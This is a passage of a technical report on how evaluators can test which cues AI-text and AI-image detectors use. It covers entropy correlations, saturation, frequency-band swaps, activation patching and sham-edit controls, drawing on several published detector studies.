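The entropy-only detector responds to nothing but entropy, yet its verdicts would correlate only modestly with entropy within each class. Among human texts, the cut-off of 2.7 lies 2.22 standard deviations below the mean, so the detector flags only 1.3% of them. The other 98.7% get the same verdict even though their entropies vary widely. For a bell-shaped statistic, the size of the correlation is φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)), where z is the distance of the cut-off from the mean in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and p is the share of texts flagged. For human texts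 this is 0.0338 / 0.1138, or about 0.30. For generated texts, the cut-off is 1.93 standard deviations above the mean and the correlation is about 0.38. Both correlations are this report's calculations from the published means and standard deviations.

This happens because the output is saturated, meaning it is at one end of its range for almost every text in the class. Commercial detectors can be just as saturated even when they report a score instead of a verdict. In the data of Karr and colleagues, Pangram's scores for human abstracts from 2013 to 2015 had a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.022. For abstracts that a language model wrote from scratch, at least half the scores rounded to 1.000. Any correlation computed within such a class will depend largely on a few unusual texts.

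Saturation can also hide a relationship between two detectors. Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for the older abstracts and their rewrites had a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers then ran every text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. Almost all scores fell close to zero, which left little variation to correlate, and the correlation fell to 0.10. Part of the original 0.72 came from pooling the abstracts with their rewrites, and some of the drop may reflect real disagreement between the detectors about the humanized texts.

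The evaluator also rarely has the developer's statistic. Al Ali and colleagues computed entropy with Llama 3.2 1B. If Plagramme computes anything similar, it may use a different model, or score each sentence without the text before it. If the evaluator's substitute correlates at 0.5 with the developer's statistic within a class, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's score, the observed correlation is half the true one. For the entropy-only detector, 0.30 becomes 0.15 and 0.38 becomes 0.19 (again the author's calculation). This detector could therefore show a correlation below 0.2 even though it uses only entropy.

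The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody outside the company knows how closely the two measures agree. An evaluator can roughly estimate the agreement by computing perplexity with several public models and correlating the results within each class. Pooling the classes would be misleading here too, because any two versions of perplexity that separate human from generated text will correlate on a mixture of both.

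### Collections where the detectors make mistakes

Saturation is a much smaller problem when a detector often errs, because its output then varies within the class. Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays. By the same formula, a detector that flagged the 23.1% of essays with the lowest entropy would have a correlation of about −0.72 with entropy. The observed correlation was approximately zero, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way for 91 essays. Even if the entropy measure were a proxy that correlated at only 0.5 with the developer's statistic, the expected correlation would be about −0.36. The proxy's correlation with that statistic would have to be below about 0.3 to account for the observed result. The TOEFL result is therefore much better evidence against heavy use of entropy than the average over the Czech collections.

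Among the TOEFL essays, the ones Plagramme flagged were not more predictable than the others, so something else about these essays probably causes most of the remaining false positives. The study does not identify it. Comparing the groups would again suggest perplexity as the cause, because the TOEFL essays have lower entropy than the American pupils' essays (2.50 against 2.99) and Plagramme flags them more often. The TOEFL debate tends to merge these two comparisons.

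The Czech false positive rates also allow a check without correlations. The table below compares each detector's rate on these texts, all written by humans, with the rate the author calculated for a detector that uses only entropy, with a cut-off of 2.7. The calculation assumes that entropy follows a bell curve in each collection.

| Human texts | Mean entropy | Entropy-only (calculated) | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
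|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | 3.30 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Learners' essays | 3.48 | 9% | 8.7% | 47.6% | 2.0% |
| Native pupils' essays | 3.19 | 16% | 6.2% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| News articles | 2.82 | 37% | 3.4% | 27.8% | 6.0% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 84% | 9.4% | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 | 2.34 | 84% | 80.2% | 66.2% | 4.0% |

Naive Bayes flagged 80.2% of the thesis abstracts, close to the 84% calculated from entropy, but only 9.4% of the Wikipedia articles, which have almost the same entropy. RobeCzech also treated the two collections very differently. A fixed cut-off on this measure can't explain these differences, because it would flag similar shares of both collections wherever it was set. Plagramme flagged few texts in either collection. None of the three can therefore be using only this kind of entropy with a fixed cut-off, unless its own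 version of the statistic ranks Wikipedia and thesis abstracts quite differently. A detector could still use entropy as one cue among several, or judge it relative to what is normal for the type of text.

Among the generated texts, all the correlations were stronger on those by Llama, whose output was not in the training data of the researchers' own two detectors. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that RobeCzech and Plagramme may rely on patterns specific to GPT models and use vocabulary when those patterns are missing. Reduced saturation could also explain the difference. Plagramme missed 35% of the Llama texts, and an entropy cut-off that missed 35% of a class would correlate with entropy at about 0.78, compared with 0.38 for one that missed 2.7%. Correlations from collections with different error rates are therefore hard to compare, and their average is hard to interpret.

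### Evidence about other detectors

The evidence suggests that one older detector makes some use of perplexity. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to identify text from GPT-2, and built it by training the language model RoBERTa on labelled examples. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran it on about 60,000 Reddit posts that they presumed were written by humans. When they controlled for post length, word length, sentence length and several other features, posts with higher perplexity got lower scores. A one-unit rise in their perplexity measure multiplied the odds of an "AI" label by 0.79. Burstiness, which they defined as variation in sentence length, had no detectable effect.

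Controlling for length matters because shorter posts got higher scores. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity because they give a language model less context. In a simple correlation, the effect of length could therefore hide part of the effect of perplexity.

The study mainly tested whether the detector flags autistic writers more often. It flagged slightly more posts from forums for autistic people (1.9% against 1.5%), but those posts had, if anything, slightly higher perplexity than the others. So although perplexity was associated with the score, it could not explain the difference between the groups.

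In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 13 detectors to compare manuscripts by non-native English speakers with professionally edited versions of the same manuscripts, 135,389 pairs in all. Four of the detectors only compute statistics of word predictability. In the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing moved all four scores slightly towards "AI", which means that it had made the texts more predictable. The score from OpenAI's RoBERTa detector also moved towards "AI", by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fits the Reddit result. The scores from two other trained classifiers, RADAR and MAGE, moved towards "human", by 0.044 and 0.130.

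If MAGE mainly used predictability, its scores should have risen. This is a better test than a correlation across different manuscripts because the author and topic stayed the same. But editors also change grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure, so MAGE may use predictability but respond more strongly to something else. Park and colleagues warn against attributing the shifts to any single feature. They also had no edited AI-generated texts for comparison.

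Their results include an extreme case of saturation. One detector relies solely on ranking each word by its predictability. At the 0.5 cut-off used for every detector, it flagged 100% of the human manuscripts both before and after editing. An evaluator looking only at these verdicts would have found no response to word predictability.

For the commercial detectors, much of the evidence consists of descriptions of how they work. In *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, published on Pangram's website, Emi (2025) explains why the two statistics are unsuitable for detecting AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, also describes Pangram as a trained classifier that does not use perplexity. Epoch AI says that a May 2026 release of GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, but this contradicts GPTZero's own notice, which is probably the better source. None of these statements rules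 out implicit reliance on perplexity.

### What a correlation can settle

A clear correlation within a class is a good reason to test a cue by editing, but it does not show that the detector uses the cue, because the detector may be responding to a related cue instead, such as length. Statistical adjustment helps only with features that someone has thought to measure.

A weak correlation counts against a claim only to the extent that the claimed use would have produced a stronger one. Before looking at the scores, the evaluator should estimate the correlation that a detector using only the cue would show at the expected error rate, then multiply it by a realistic estimate of how well the stand-in tracks the cue. If the result is 0.15, the evaluator can conclude little from an observed correlation of 0.1. If it is 0.36, as for the TOEFL essays, an observed correlation of zero is evidence against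 the claim. The evaluator can improve the test by choosing types of text on which the detector often errs, or by using log-odds or raw outputs, but picking individual texts because of their scores would distort the correlation.

In favourable conditions, measuring association can refute the claim that a system uses only one cue, and can make it hard to defend the claim that it mainly uses that cue. It cannot support the claim that a system does not use a cue, because the effects of two related cues can cancel. There is good evidence that entropy is not the only cue used by the three detectors in the Czech study, and that it is not the main cue for Plagramme on the TOEFL essays. It remains unproven that the three detectors work without relying on perplexity.

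### An edit to the spaces

The Czech study also includes an intervention, prompted by a suspicious result. RobeCzech correctly passed 71.6% of the native pupils' essays but only 52.4% of the learners' essays, which looked like the bias the researchers were investigating. They then found that the native pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the screen but prevent a line break. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced these with ordinary spaces, without changing any words, accuracy on the native essays fell to 42.4%, below the 52.4% for learners' essays. This was a net change of about 131 verdicts out of 450.

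Correlations with entropy, word length or vocabulary would not have revealed this character. Even a detailed audit of the training data would have missed it, because it was absent from all the other collections, including the one used for training. The edit shows that something about the spaces affected the verdicts, and it rules out topic, grammar and word choice as explanations for the change.

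The edit does not rule out perplexity as the cue, though. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat rare tokens as a sign of human writing, and rare tokens are also hard for a language model to predict. Replacing an unusual character with a common one may therefore have lowered the essays' entropy too. Measuring entropy before and after the replacement would show whether the edit changed both cues.

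## Changing the claimed cue and nothing else

Al Ali and colleagues replaced the non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays, which removed one property of the input without changing the words. Removal is one of five ways to manipulate a cue, and each is used to answer a different question. The table applies all five to a developer's claim that a detector flags generated images because they contain a grid pattern.

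| Design | What the evaluator does | What the result shows | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | deletes the grid from generated images | whether the score needed the grid in those images | an edit can delete the cue without damaging the rest |
| Insertion | adds the grid to photographs | whether the grid is enough to raise the score | the worry is false flags on genuine inputs that happen to contain the cue |
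| Graded change | adds or weakens the grid in several steps | how the score depends on the dose, including any threshold | the cue varies in ordinary use, as compression does |
| Swap | exchanges the grid between two matched images | how much of the difference in score goes with the grid | deleting the cue would wreck the input, but matched pairs exist |
| Cue conflict | builds images in which the grid points to one label and the JPEG traces to the other | which cue wins at those strengths | two named cues are rivals |

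Grommelt and colleagues in effect ran a cue-conflict test when they compressed generated images, because the generator's traces then indicated "generated" and the JPEG traces indicated "real." The best-known cue-conflict images combine one object's shape with another's texture and come from comparisons of networks with people. Which cue a detector follows depends on how strong each cue is. A detector that follows the JPEG traces under heavy compression may still follow the generator's traces under light compression, so an evaluator should use strengths that occur in real inputs.

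### Removing and inserting a pattern

Many image generators build a small internal picture and enlarge it, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. The pattern appears as isolated peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which records how much energy the image has at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. Researchers have often treated these peaks as a strong sign of a generated image. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors need them. They set the spectrum to zero at and around the peak positions, converted it back into an image and ran the detectors again, using 1,000 images from each of eight generators.

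Five trained detectors had worked well enough on the untouched images to be worth testing. After the most thorough removal of the peaks, the share of generated images flagged fell by 51% for one detector, 26% for another and less than 10% for the other three. To check that the edit worked, the researchers also built two simple detectors that measure only the peaks. These lost 83% and 97% of their detections.

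The average was 51%, but results varied widely by generator. That detector lost 98% of its detections on images from Midjourney and 92% on images from Flux.1, but none on images from Leonardo AI. It may have used the peaks only for some generators, or the Leonardo AI images may have contained enough other evidence for it to detect them without the peaks. A removal test on one generator's images is therefore weak evidence about which cues a detector uses on another's.

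Mandelli and colleagues counted only verdicts, so they could have missed large falls in scores that stayed above the cut-off. Their results refute the claim that most of these detectors need the peaks to flag an image, but do not show that the detectors ignore the peaks. The researchers think it is premature to call the peaks irrelevant.

An edit can also remove only part of the claimed cue. For images from Flux 1.1 Pro, deleting the peaks of the 8-pixel pattern had no effect on the simple detector that measures a 16-pixel pattern, but deleting the peaks of the 16-pixel pattern cut its detections by 75%. An evaluator who stopped after the first edit might have wrongly concluded that the detector did not rely on peaks, even though it uses nothing else.

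The edit can also add something. When the researchers removed peaks from photographs that they had passed through part of an image generator, some detectors flagged more of the photographs as generated. Losing evidence for "generated" can't explain that increase, so a removal test needs a sham edit of similar size for comparison.

Running a photograph through a generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image into a compact code and expands it again, is an insertion test. The picture looks almost the same afterwards, but it carries traces of the generator's processing. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, did this to photographs and found that their detector still accepted 95.5% of them as real, compared with 97.9% before. The autoencoder's traces are therefore rarely enough to make that detector flag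 a photograph.

Other detectors respond very differently to the same traces. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested detectors on photographs in which a generator had replaced one region. Most detectors' scores depended on the processing trace across the whole picture, not on the generated content.

### Changing the dose

An edit at only one strength can miss a threshold or be so strong that it damages everything else in the image. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) therefore edits each image at increasing strengths, for example by compressing it at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 10. At each strength, it subtracts the original image's score from the edited image's score, then averages these differences separately for photographs and generated images.

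To see how a detector known to rely on compression behaves, they trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images. For one detector, they compressed both classes at random quality levels. For each of the other two, they compressed only one class.

| Compressed in training | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| both classes, at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
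| photographs only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| generated images only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The scores run from 0 for a photograph to 1 for a generated image. Compressing images of either class lowered the scores from the detector trained with only the photographs compressed, and raised the scores from the detector trained with only the generated images compressed. A standard robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and reports accuracy, gave very similar results for the two detectors, although they had learned opposite rules.

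Ricker and colleagues call a detector biased if the average score shifts of the two classes do not cancel out. They reason that if compression only destroys evidence, the scores of photographs and generated images should both drift towards 0.5. But a detector might rely on a generator's trace and classify every image without it as a photograph. If compression destroys the trace, the scores of generated images might fall from 0.95 to 0.10 while those of photographs stay at 0.05. The shifts of −0.85 and 0 do not cancel, even though this detector does not use compression as a cue.

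As in the tests by Grommelt and colleagues, photographs are more informative than generated images, because they have no traces of generation to lose. Lost traces therefore cannot explain why compression lowered the photographs' scores by 0.49 on average for the detector trained on compressed photographs. This check needs photographs that start with fairly high scores, because a score of 0.02 can barely fall.

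### The share of the gap

Some cues cannot be deleted without making the input look unnatural. Removing an image's low frequencies, which carry the broad areas of light and colour, leaves only edges on a grey background. Any detector might fail on such a picture, whatever cue it normally uses. Swapping a photograph's low frequencies for those of a closely matched generated image avoids this problem because the result still looks like an ordinary picture.

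The evaluator can express the result as a share by dividing the change in score that the transplanted cue causes by the gap between the two sources' scores. Suppose a detector gives a real image 0.05, its generated counterpart 0.95, and the real image with the generated image's low frequencies 0.80. The transplant raised the score by 0.75 out of a gap of 0.90, so the share is 83%.

The high frequencies may not account for all of the remaining 17%. Suppose the opposite hybrid, with real low frequencies and generated high frequencies, scores 0.15. Inserting the generated high frequencies then raised the real image's score by 0.10, which is 11% of the gap, so the two shares add up to only 94%.

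The evaluator can use the same two hybrids to measure how much of the gap closes when part of the generated image is replaced. Replacing its low frequencies with real ones lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15, which closes 89% of the gap. Replacing its high frequencies instead lowers the score to 0.80, which closes 17%. These shares add up to 106%. The low frequencies therefore account for 83% or 89% of the gap, depending on which image the evaluator starts from, and a report should give both figures.

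The share also depends on the scale of the scores. Converting the same three scores of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.80 to log-odds lowers the low frequencies' share from 83% to 74%. A share can also fall outside 0 to 100% if the hybrid scores higher than the generated image or lower than the real one.

When the two sources in a pair have almost equal scores, noise can distort the percentage. If they score 0.50 and 0.52, for example, a random change of 0.02 in the hybrid's score counts as 100% of the gap. Dividing the average score change over all pairs by the average gap is safer. Evaluators can also leave out pairs with small gaps, but the result then describes only the inputs that the detector already separates.

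Finally, a share depends both on how strongly the detector responds to the cue and on how much the cue differs between the two sources. If the two images have nearly identical high frequencies, exchanging those frequencies will have little effect, even if the detector is very sensitive to them.

### Redundant cues

Shares are furthest from 100% when one cue can substitute for another. The next table shows how three invented detectors score an image with neither, one, or both of the generated bands.

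| Detector | Neither | Low only | High only | Both | Shares when inserted (low, high) | Shares when removed (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds the evidence | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |
| flags if either is present | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| flags only if both are present | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The "either" detector uses only these two bands, but removing just one has no effect because the other is enough to produce the same output.

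Scoring all four combinations of the two cues shows whether their effects add up. The evaluator takes the score with both cues, subtracts each of the two single-cue scores and adds the score with neither. The result, called the interaction, is zero if the effects add up. It is −0.90 for the "either" detector and +0.90 for the "both" detector. For the hybrids with scores of 0.80 and 0.15, it is 0.05, so those two bands act almost independently.

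Each added cue doubles the number of combinations, so ten cues would require 1,024 versions of every image. An evaluator can also include only cues that someone has thought of. If removing the spectral peaks changes few verdicts, the detectors may ignore the peaks, or another trace that nobody thought to test may be sufficient. Inserting the peaks into photographs, which lack the other trace, would help distinguish between these explanations.

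### What detectors of generated images respond to

The usual account is that these detectors use high-frequency artifacts. It goes back to studies from around 2020, which found that generated images had distinctive frequency spectra and traced the differences to the layers that enlarge the image inside the generator. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) describes later findings that a small change to those layers could remove the artifacts. Developers still built many detectors around such artifacts. These detectors tend to do badly on images from social networks, because resizing and compression remove fine detail.

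Detectors built on a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on an enormous collection of images for general use, are much more robust. Their developers leave the network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its output. Cozzolino and colleagues trained such a classifier on the output of the foundation model DINOv3, using images from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across ten generators, the detector's AUC averaged 98.8%, and its accuracy remained fairly stable under JPEG compression down to a quality of 55. This made it doubtful that the detector relied on high-frequency cues, but robustness alone could not show which cue it did use.

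To find out, the researchers needed pairs of images with the same content, one real and one generated. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. One version of this procedure is deterministic after the random start, so it can run approximately in reverse, from a photograph back towards noise. The researchers ran it partway backwards and then forwards again to produce a regenerated copy of the photograph. The further back they went, the more of the copy came from the diffusion model.

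They regenerated 1,000 photographs at many depths with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The copies' measured similarity to the originals stayed almost constant until about half the full depth. The detector's average score rose much earlier, and passed 0.5 while the copies were still nearly identical to the photographs. This is a graded-change test that varies the amount of regeneration. The result rules out strange hands, impossible shadows and other visible mistakes as the main reason for these flags.

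The researchers then exchanged frequency bands between each photograph and its copy at 40% depth. They made one hybrid with real low frequencies and generated high frequencies, and another with the reverse, moving the boundary between the bands in steps. They tested two detectors based on DINOv3 and one based on MetaCLIP 2. In all three, the score depended mainly on the low frequencies. Hybrids with real low frequencies tended to pass as photographs, even when the real part covered only the range from 0 to 0.05. Hybrids with generated low frequencies scored higher as the boundary rose, until the effect levelled off at about 0.25.

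If these figures are in cycles per pixel, as is usual, the range up to 0.05 contains only patterns that repeat every 20 pixels or more. These are much coarser than the fine grids in the older account.

The levelling off at 0.25 is less informative. The photographs measured 512 by 512 pixels, and the detectors shrink every image to 224 by 224 before processing it. Shrinking removes almost everything above about 0.22 cycles per pixel (0.5 × 224 / 512). If the researchers exchanged the bands at full size, detail much finer than that could hardly have affected the score, whatever the foundation model had learned. So the detectors as built do not use the finest detail, but this may be partly because they never receive it. Shrinking does not explain the effect of the lowest frequencies.

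Cozzolino and colleagues found that copies at successive depths differed mainly at low frequencies, so exchanging the low band probably changed the image more than exchanging the high band. The experiment shows which differences drive the detector's verdicts on these copies, which is what someone who relies on the detector needs to know. It does not show that the detector is more sensitive to low frequencies when the changes are equally large.

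The results cover a narrow range of images. The researchers regenerated photographs with two versions of Stable Diffusion but used only version 2.1 for the exchange. They also exchanged bands only where the detector had flagged the regenerated copy. The cue might be different in copies the detector missed, or in images generated from text alone. The detector also worked well on PixelDiT, a recent generator that has no autoencoder, but nobody has repeated the exchange on images from such generators. Nobody yet knows what the low-frequency trace consists of.

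A study by another group, *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that "low frequencies" is too simple a name for the cue. The group removed part of the spectrum instead of using a swap. Accuracy was up to 16 percentage points higher when they kept only the lower part than when they kept only the upper part. But when they cut the low-frequency images into patches and shuffled them, accuracy fell to near chance, even though most of the low-frequency content was still there.

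The low frequencies helped only while the parts of the picture were in their proper places. Huang and colleagues conclude from this interaction that the detector depends on the coherence of the whole image. The conclusion is plausible, but shuffling also creates sharp edges where patches from different places meet. In a separate test without filtering, shuffling patches only within small neighbourhoods lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on average, while blanking out half of the patches lowered it by 0.1. Arrangement therefore matters, but the near-chance results on completely scrambled pictures probably overstate how much.

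#### Compression and resolution

Compression format and image size are the best-documented alternative explanations when a detector appears to recognise a generator's traces. Cozzolino and colleagues reduced this risk by training on a version of GenImage from which Grommelt and colleagues had removed the differences in format and size. Their detector also seems not to need JPEG traces to recognise a photograph, since it passed 97.9% of the photographs from RAISE, a collection of uncompressed originals. Grommelt and colleagues' Midjourney-trained detector often wrongly flagged uncompressed photographs.

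Ricker and colleagues applied their graded changes to six published detectors and found bias in all of them. Stronger JPEG compression lowered the scores of two detectors, AIDE and SPAI. AIDE's accuracy on one pair of image collections improved with compression, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have mistaken the bias for robustness. Enlarging an image raised the scores of three detectors, and rotation affected all six. WebP compression moved one detector's scores in the opposite direction from JPEG's usual effect.

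Some of these shifts might come from lost traces rather than a learned shortcut, for the reason given above. The difference may hardly matter to users, since a photographer who enlarges a picture before uploading it can get a higher score either way.

#### High-frequency traces that still work

High frequencies can still be useful for detection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, report that energy in photographs keeps falling as detail gets finer, while in generated images it falls and then rises again near the upper limit of the spectrum. They found this rise in images from several families of generator, including diffusion models, even though total high-frequency energy was too high for some generators and too low for others.

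They also tested where the upturn comes from. Generators alternate between filters and simple nonlinear functions, which can create frequencies absent from their input. Removing the nonlinear functions from a Stable Diffusion autoencoder made the upturn almost disappear. This removal test on the generator gives good reason to expect the cue in images from future models, but it does not show that any particular detector uses it.

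The researchers' own detector also needs this test. During training, an extra module that reads the spectrum guides the main network. The finished detector works from the pixels without this module. Its good performance on nine public data sets doesn't show that it uses the spectral upturn to detect generated images. To test that claim, someone would have to flatten the upturn in generated images and measure the change in score.

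Other detectors use frequency information by design. Roy and Minu give a network only the frequency spectrum of each image, and their best version classified 85.5% of test images correctly. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) makes a small disturbance to an image's high frequencies and scores the image by how much a vision model's description of it changes. A small change in the description counts as a sign that the image is generated. The high-frequency disturbance is part of the scoring formula, much as word probabilities are in DetectGPT.

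The claim that detectors of generated images use high frequencies is true of some systems and false or doubtful for others. Training data can change which cues a detector uses, even when the architecture is the same. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained the same network on two sets of photographs, one passed through an autoencoder and the other through a network that restores degraded pictures. The detector trained on the autoencoder set was better at detecting images from diffusion models, and the other was better at detecting images from generative adversarial networks. The two had presumably learned different cues, which is another reason to test a specific release.

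### The same swap inside a network

An evaluator who has a network's weights can make the exchange inside it, as Huang and Chang did with their shape-counting network. This is usually called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in". The evaluator first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activity with the saved values. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark.

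An internal swap still requires a matched pair of inputs that differ only in the claimed cue, because the pair determines what the test can find. If the saved activity comes from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, for example, the same procedure finds components that respond to the language.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, divides the effect of such a swap by the gap between the two original runs, which is the share measure again. The direction matters here too, because copying activity from a run with the cue into one without it tests whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it.

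Redundancy inside a network can be harder to spot than redundancy between two cues in an image. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until an intervention disables the main one and then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an evaluator who measured only the final output would have seen about 30% of the main component's effect.

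Changing the cue in the wrong place can also produce a false negative. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested networks that classify images. For 2,488 pairs of images, Yıldırım combined the sizes of the network's internal values for one image with the signs (positive or negative) of its values for the other, then recorded which image's class the network chose. In the last block of ViT-B/16, 91% of the answers matched the image that supplied the signs.

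In another network, ResNet-50, the swap seemed to do nothing. This was because each block ends by setting all negative values to zero, and Yıldırım had exchanged signs after that step, when no negative signs were left. The same swap just before the step redirected up to 88% of the answers. The first result alone would have suggested that ResNet-50 does not use the signs.

An internal swap also cannot replace an experiment on the input, because a developer's claim usually concerns a property of the input, such as an image's low frequencies. The swap shows which part of the network's activity determines the answer, but connecting that activity to something in the image takes a further step. In the two networks that Yıldırım trained for the study, swapping the corresponding property of the raw pixels redirected only about 14% of the answers, compared with about 75% for the swap inside the network.

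Researchers have begun to apply these methods to detectors and graders. *Why Fake?* (2026) strengthens or weakens internal patterns in a detector of manipulated faces to see whether the detector's verdict changes. A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), makes internal swaps in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during language model training. Its pairs come from existing data in which people have marked one answer as better than another. Such pairs are convenient, but the better answer may also be longer, more polite or more carefully formatted, so a component that changes the score might carry information about any of these differences.

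For image detectors, the frequency hybrids could supply much cleaner pairs. A photograph and the same photograph with its low frequencies replaced by generated ones differ only in that band. An evaluator could save the network's activity for the hybrid and copy it into the run for the photograph, one layer at a time. The layer at which the score begins to rise would show where the low-frequency evidence takes effect.

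## Controls that show the test itself works

An edit can change a detector's score for reasons unrelated to the claimed cue. Suppose an evaluator blurs generated images to remove their grid pattern, and the score falls by 0.20. The blur may also have removed fine texture, or the editing program may have left marks. The blurred images may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case their scores mean little. If the score had not changed, the blur might have been too light to remove the grid.

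Each of these problems has a control. A manipulation check reveals changes to other cues, a sham edit reveals traces of editing, and applying the edit at several strengths shows where inputs become unnatural. A positive control shows whether the edit is strong enough to reveal a cue that a detector uses.

### Measuring what the edit changed

A manipulation check measures the cues before and after the edit. It should show that the claimed cue changed by the intended amount and that other cues stayed roughly the same. For the edit to the spaces in the Czech essays, the other cue to measure would be entropy.

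Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, check their edits unusually thoroughly. One of their classifiers separates land birds from waterbirds, and the background matched the type of bird in 95% of its training pictures. To remove this cue, they keep the bird and replace a water background with a land one, or the reverse. Outside the edited area, the average pixel difference must be at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A separate vision model must also describe the bird almost identically in both pictures. Wang and Lu then inspect 100 pairs from each editing method for halos, leftover pieces and other damage, and revise the method if more than five fail.

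Such strict limits are practical when a picture is made of separate layers. A generative model gives much less control, as an audit of medical classifiers shows. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in magnified photographs of skin. Dermatologists score such photographs on seven features, including pigmentation, visible blood vessels and a bluish-white veil. The researchers trained an image generator with a "knob" for each feature. Turning one knob from 0 to 1, with everything else fixed, should give the same lesion more of that feature. They then measured how much this changed each classifier's log-odds of melanoma.

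They checked the knobs with a second feature detector because the first had labelled the generator's training images, so its errors would have affected both the knobs and the check. Only four knobs reliably raised their own feature more than any other knob did, and even these changed other features. The pigmentation knob raised measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil by 7.2.

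Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the log-odds of the six main classifiers by 2.77 on average. Rahman and colleagues used a regression to divide this effect among the measured changes in the images. Depending on the classifier, it assigned 0.38 to 1.38 to pigmentation, 0.38 to 1.40 to average colour and 0.09 to 0.50 to the veil. Colour therefore contributed about as much as the feature named on the knob. (More pigment darkens a lesion, so some of the colour change arguably belongs to the feature.)

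Side effects can also make classifiers seem to largely ignore a feature they respond to. The blood-vessel knob raised the log-odds by only 0.29 on average, but it also unintentionally reduced other features. In the regression, the vessels themselves raised the log-odds by 0.40 to 1.25, while the reductions in other features lowered them by 0.12 to 0.77.

These breakdowns are rough because the researchers devised the regression after seeing the audit's results, and the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses. The second feature detector was also weak on photographs from another centre, where it separated atypical from typical pigment networks (the brown lattice in many lesions) with an AUC of only 0.58. Simpler evidence suggests that the veil does not explain the pigmentation result. In 31 generated sequences where pigmentation rose more than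 any other measured feature, the log-odds still rose by about 2.

### Comparing the real edit with a sham

A sham edit uses the same process as the real edit and changes about as much of the input, but leaves the claimed cue intact. To test whether a classifier uses a grid pattern, an evaluator could delete the pattern's peaks from an image's frequency spectrum, then delete the same number of non-peak points from the spectrum of a second copy. If the score falls by 0.12 after the real edit and by 0.09 after the sham edit, only about 0.03 of the drop can be attributed to the grid.

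In the bird pictures, Wang and Lu's sham replaces one water scene with another. This gives the bird a new background and outline, but the background still points to the same type of bird. They used this sham in a form of activation patching. One layer at a time, they overwrote the activity at the cue's location with activity from the picture without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the score this reversed.

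In early layers, the replacement reversed much of the effect. In 86% to 93% of pairs, the share of the effect it reversed later fell to 20% or less and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers, with the drop typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu repeated the procedure with activity from the sham picture, and with same-sized regions next to the cue or at random locations. Neither the sham nor the random regions produced the same pattern, and neighbouring regions gave an intermediate result. This comparison is good evidence that the cue's location and identity matter, but they report it as representative curves and a description, which do not give the size of the sham's effect.

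The study also cannot measure how often classifiers use backgrounds, because it includes only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5, measured before the network converts scores to probabilities. That selection makes sense for tracing a known effect through a network. But the threshold applied only to the real edit, so some pairs may have qualified because the classifier reacts to any new background. Requiring the real edit to lower the score by at least 0.5 more than the sham edit did would have excluded those pairs.

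### Unnatural inputs and weak edits

An edit can push an input outside the range the system was trained on. In the melanoma study, about four in five test images from the uncorrected generator had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. The researchers traced this to the random noise each image starts from, and adjusting that noise reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The correction mattered because changing the colour alone shifted the classifiers' log-odds by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

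Some generated images still produced extreme scores. The lowest log-odds was about −6,525, while the melanoma classifiers' scores on real photographs had standard deviations of only 2.1 to 3.4. Rahman and colleagues capped all log-odds at 15 in either direction, which keeps such an image from dominating an average but doesn't make its score meaningful.

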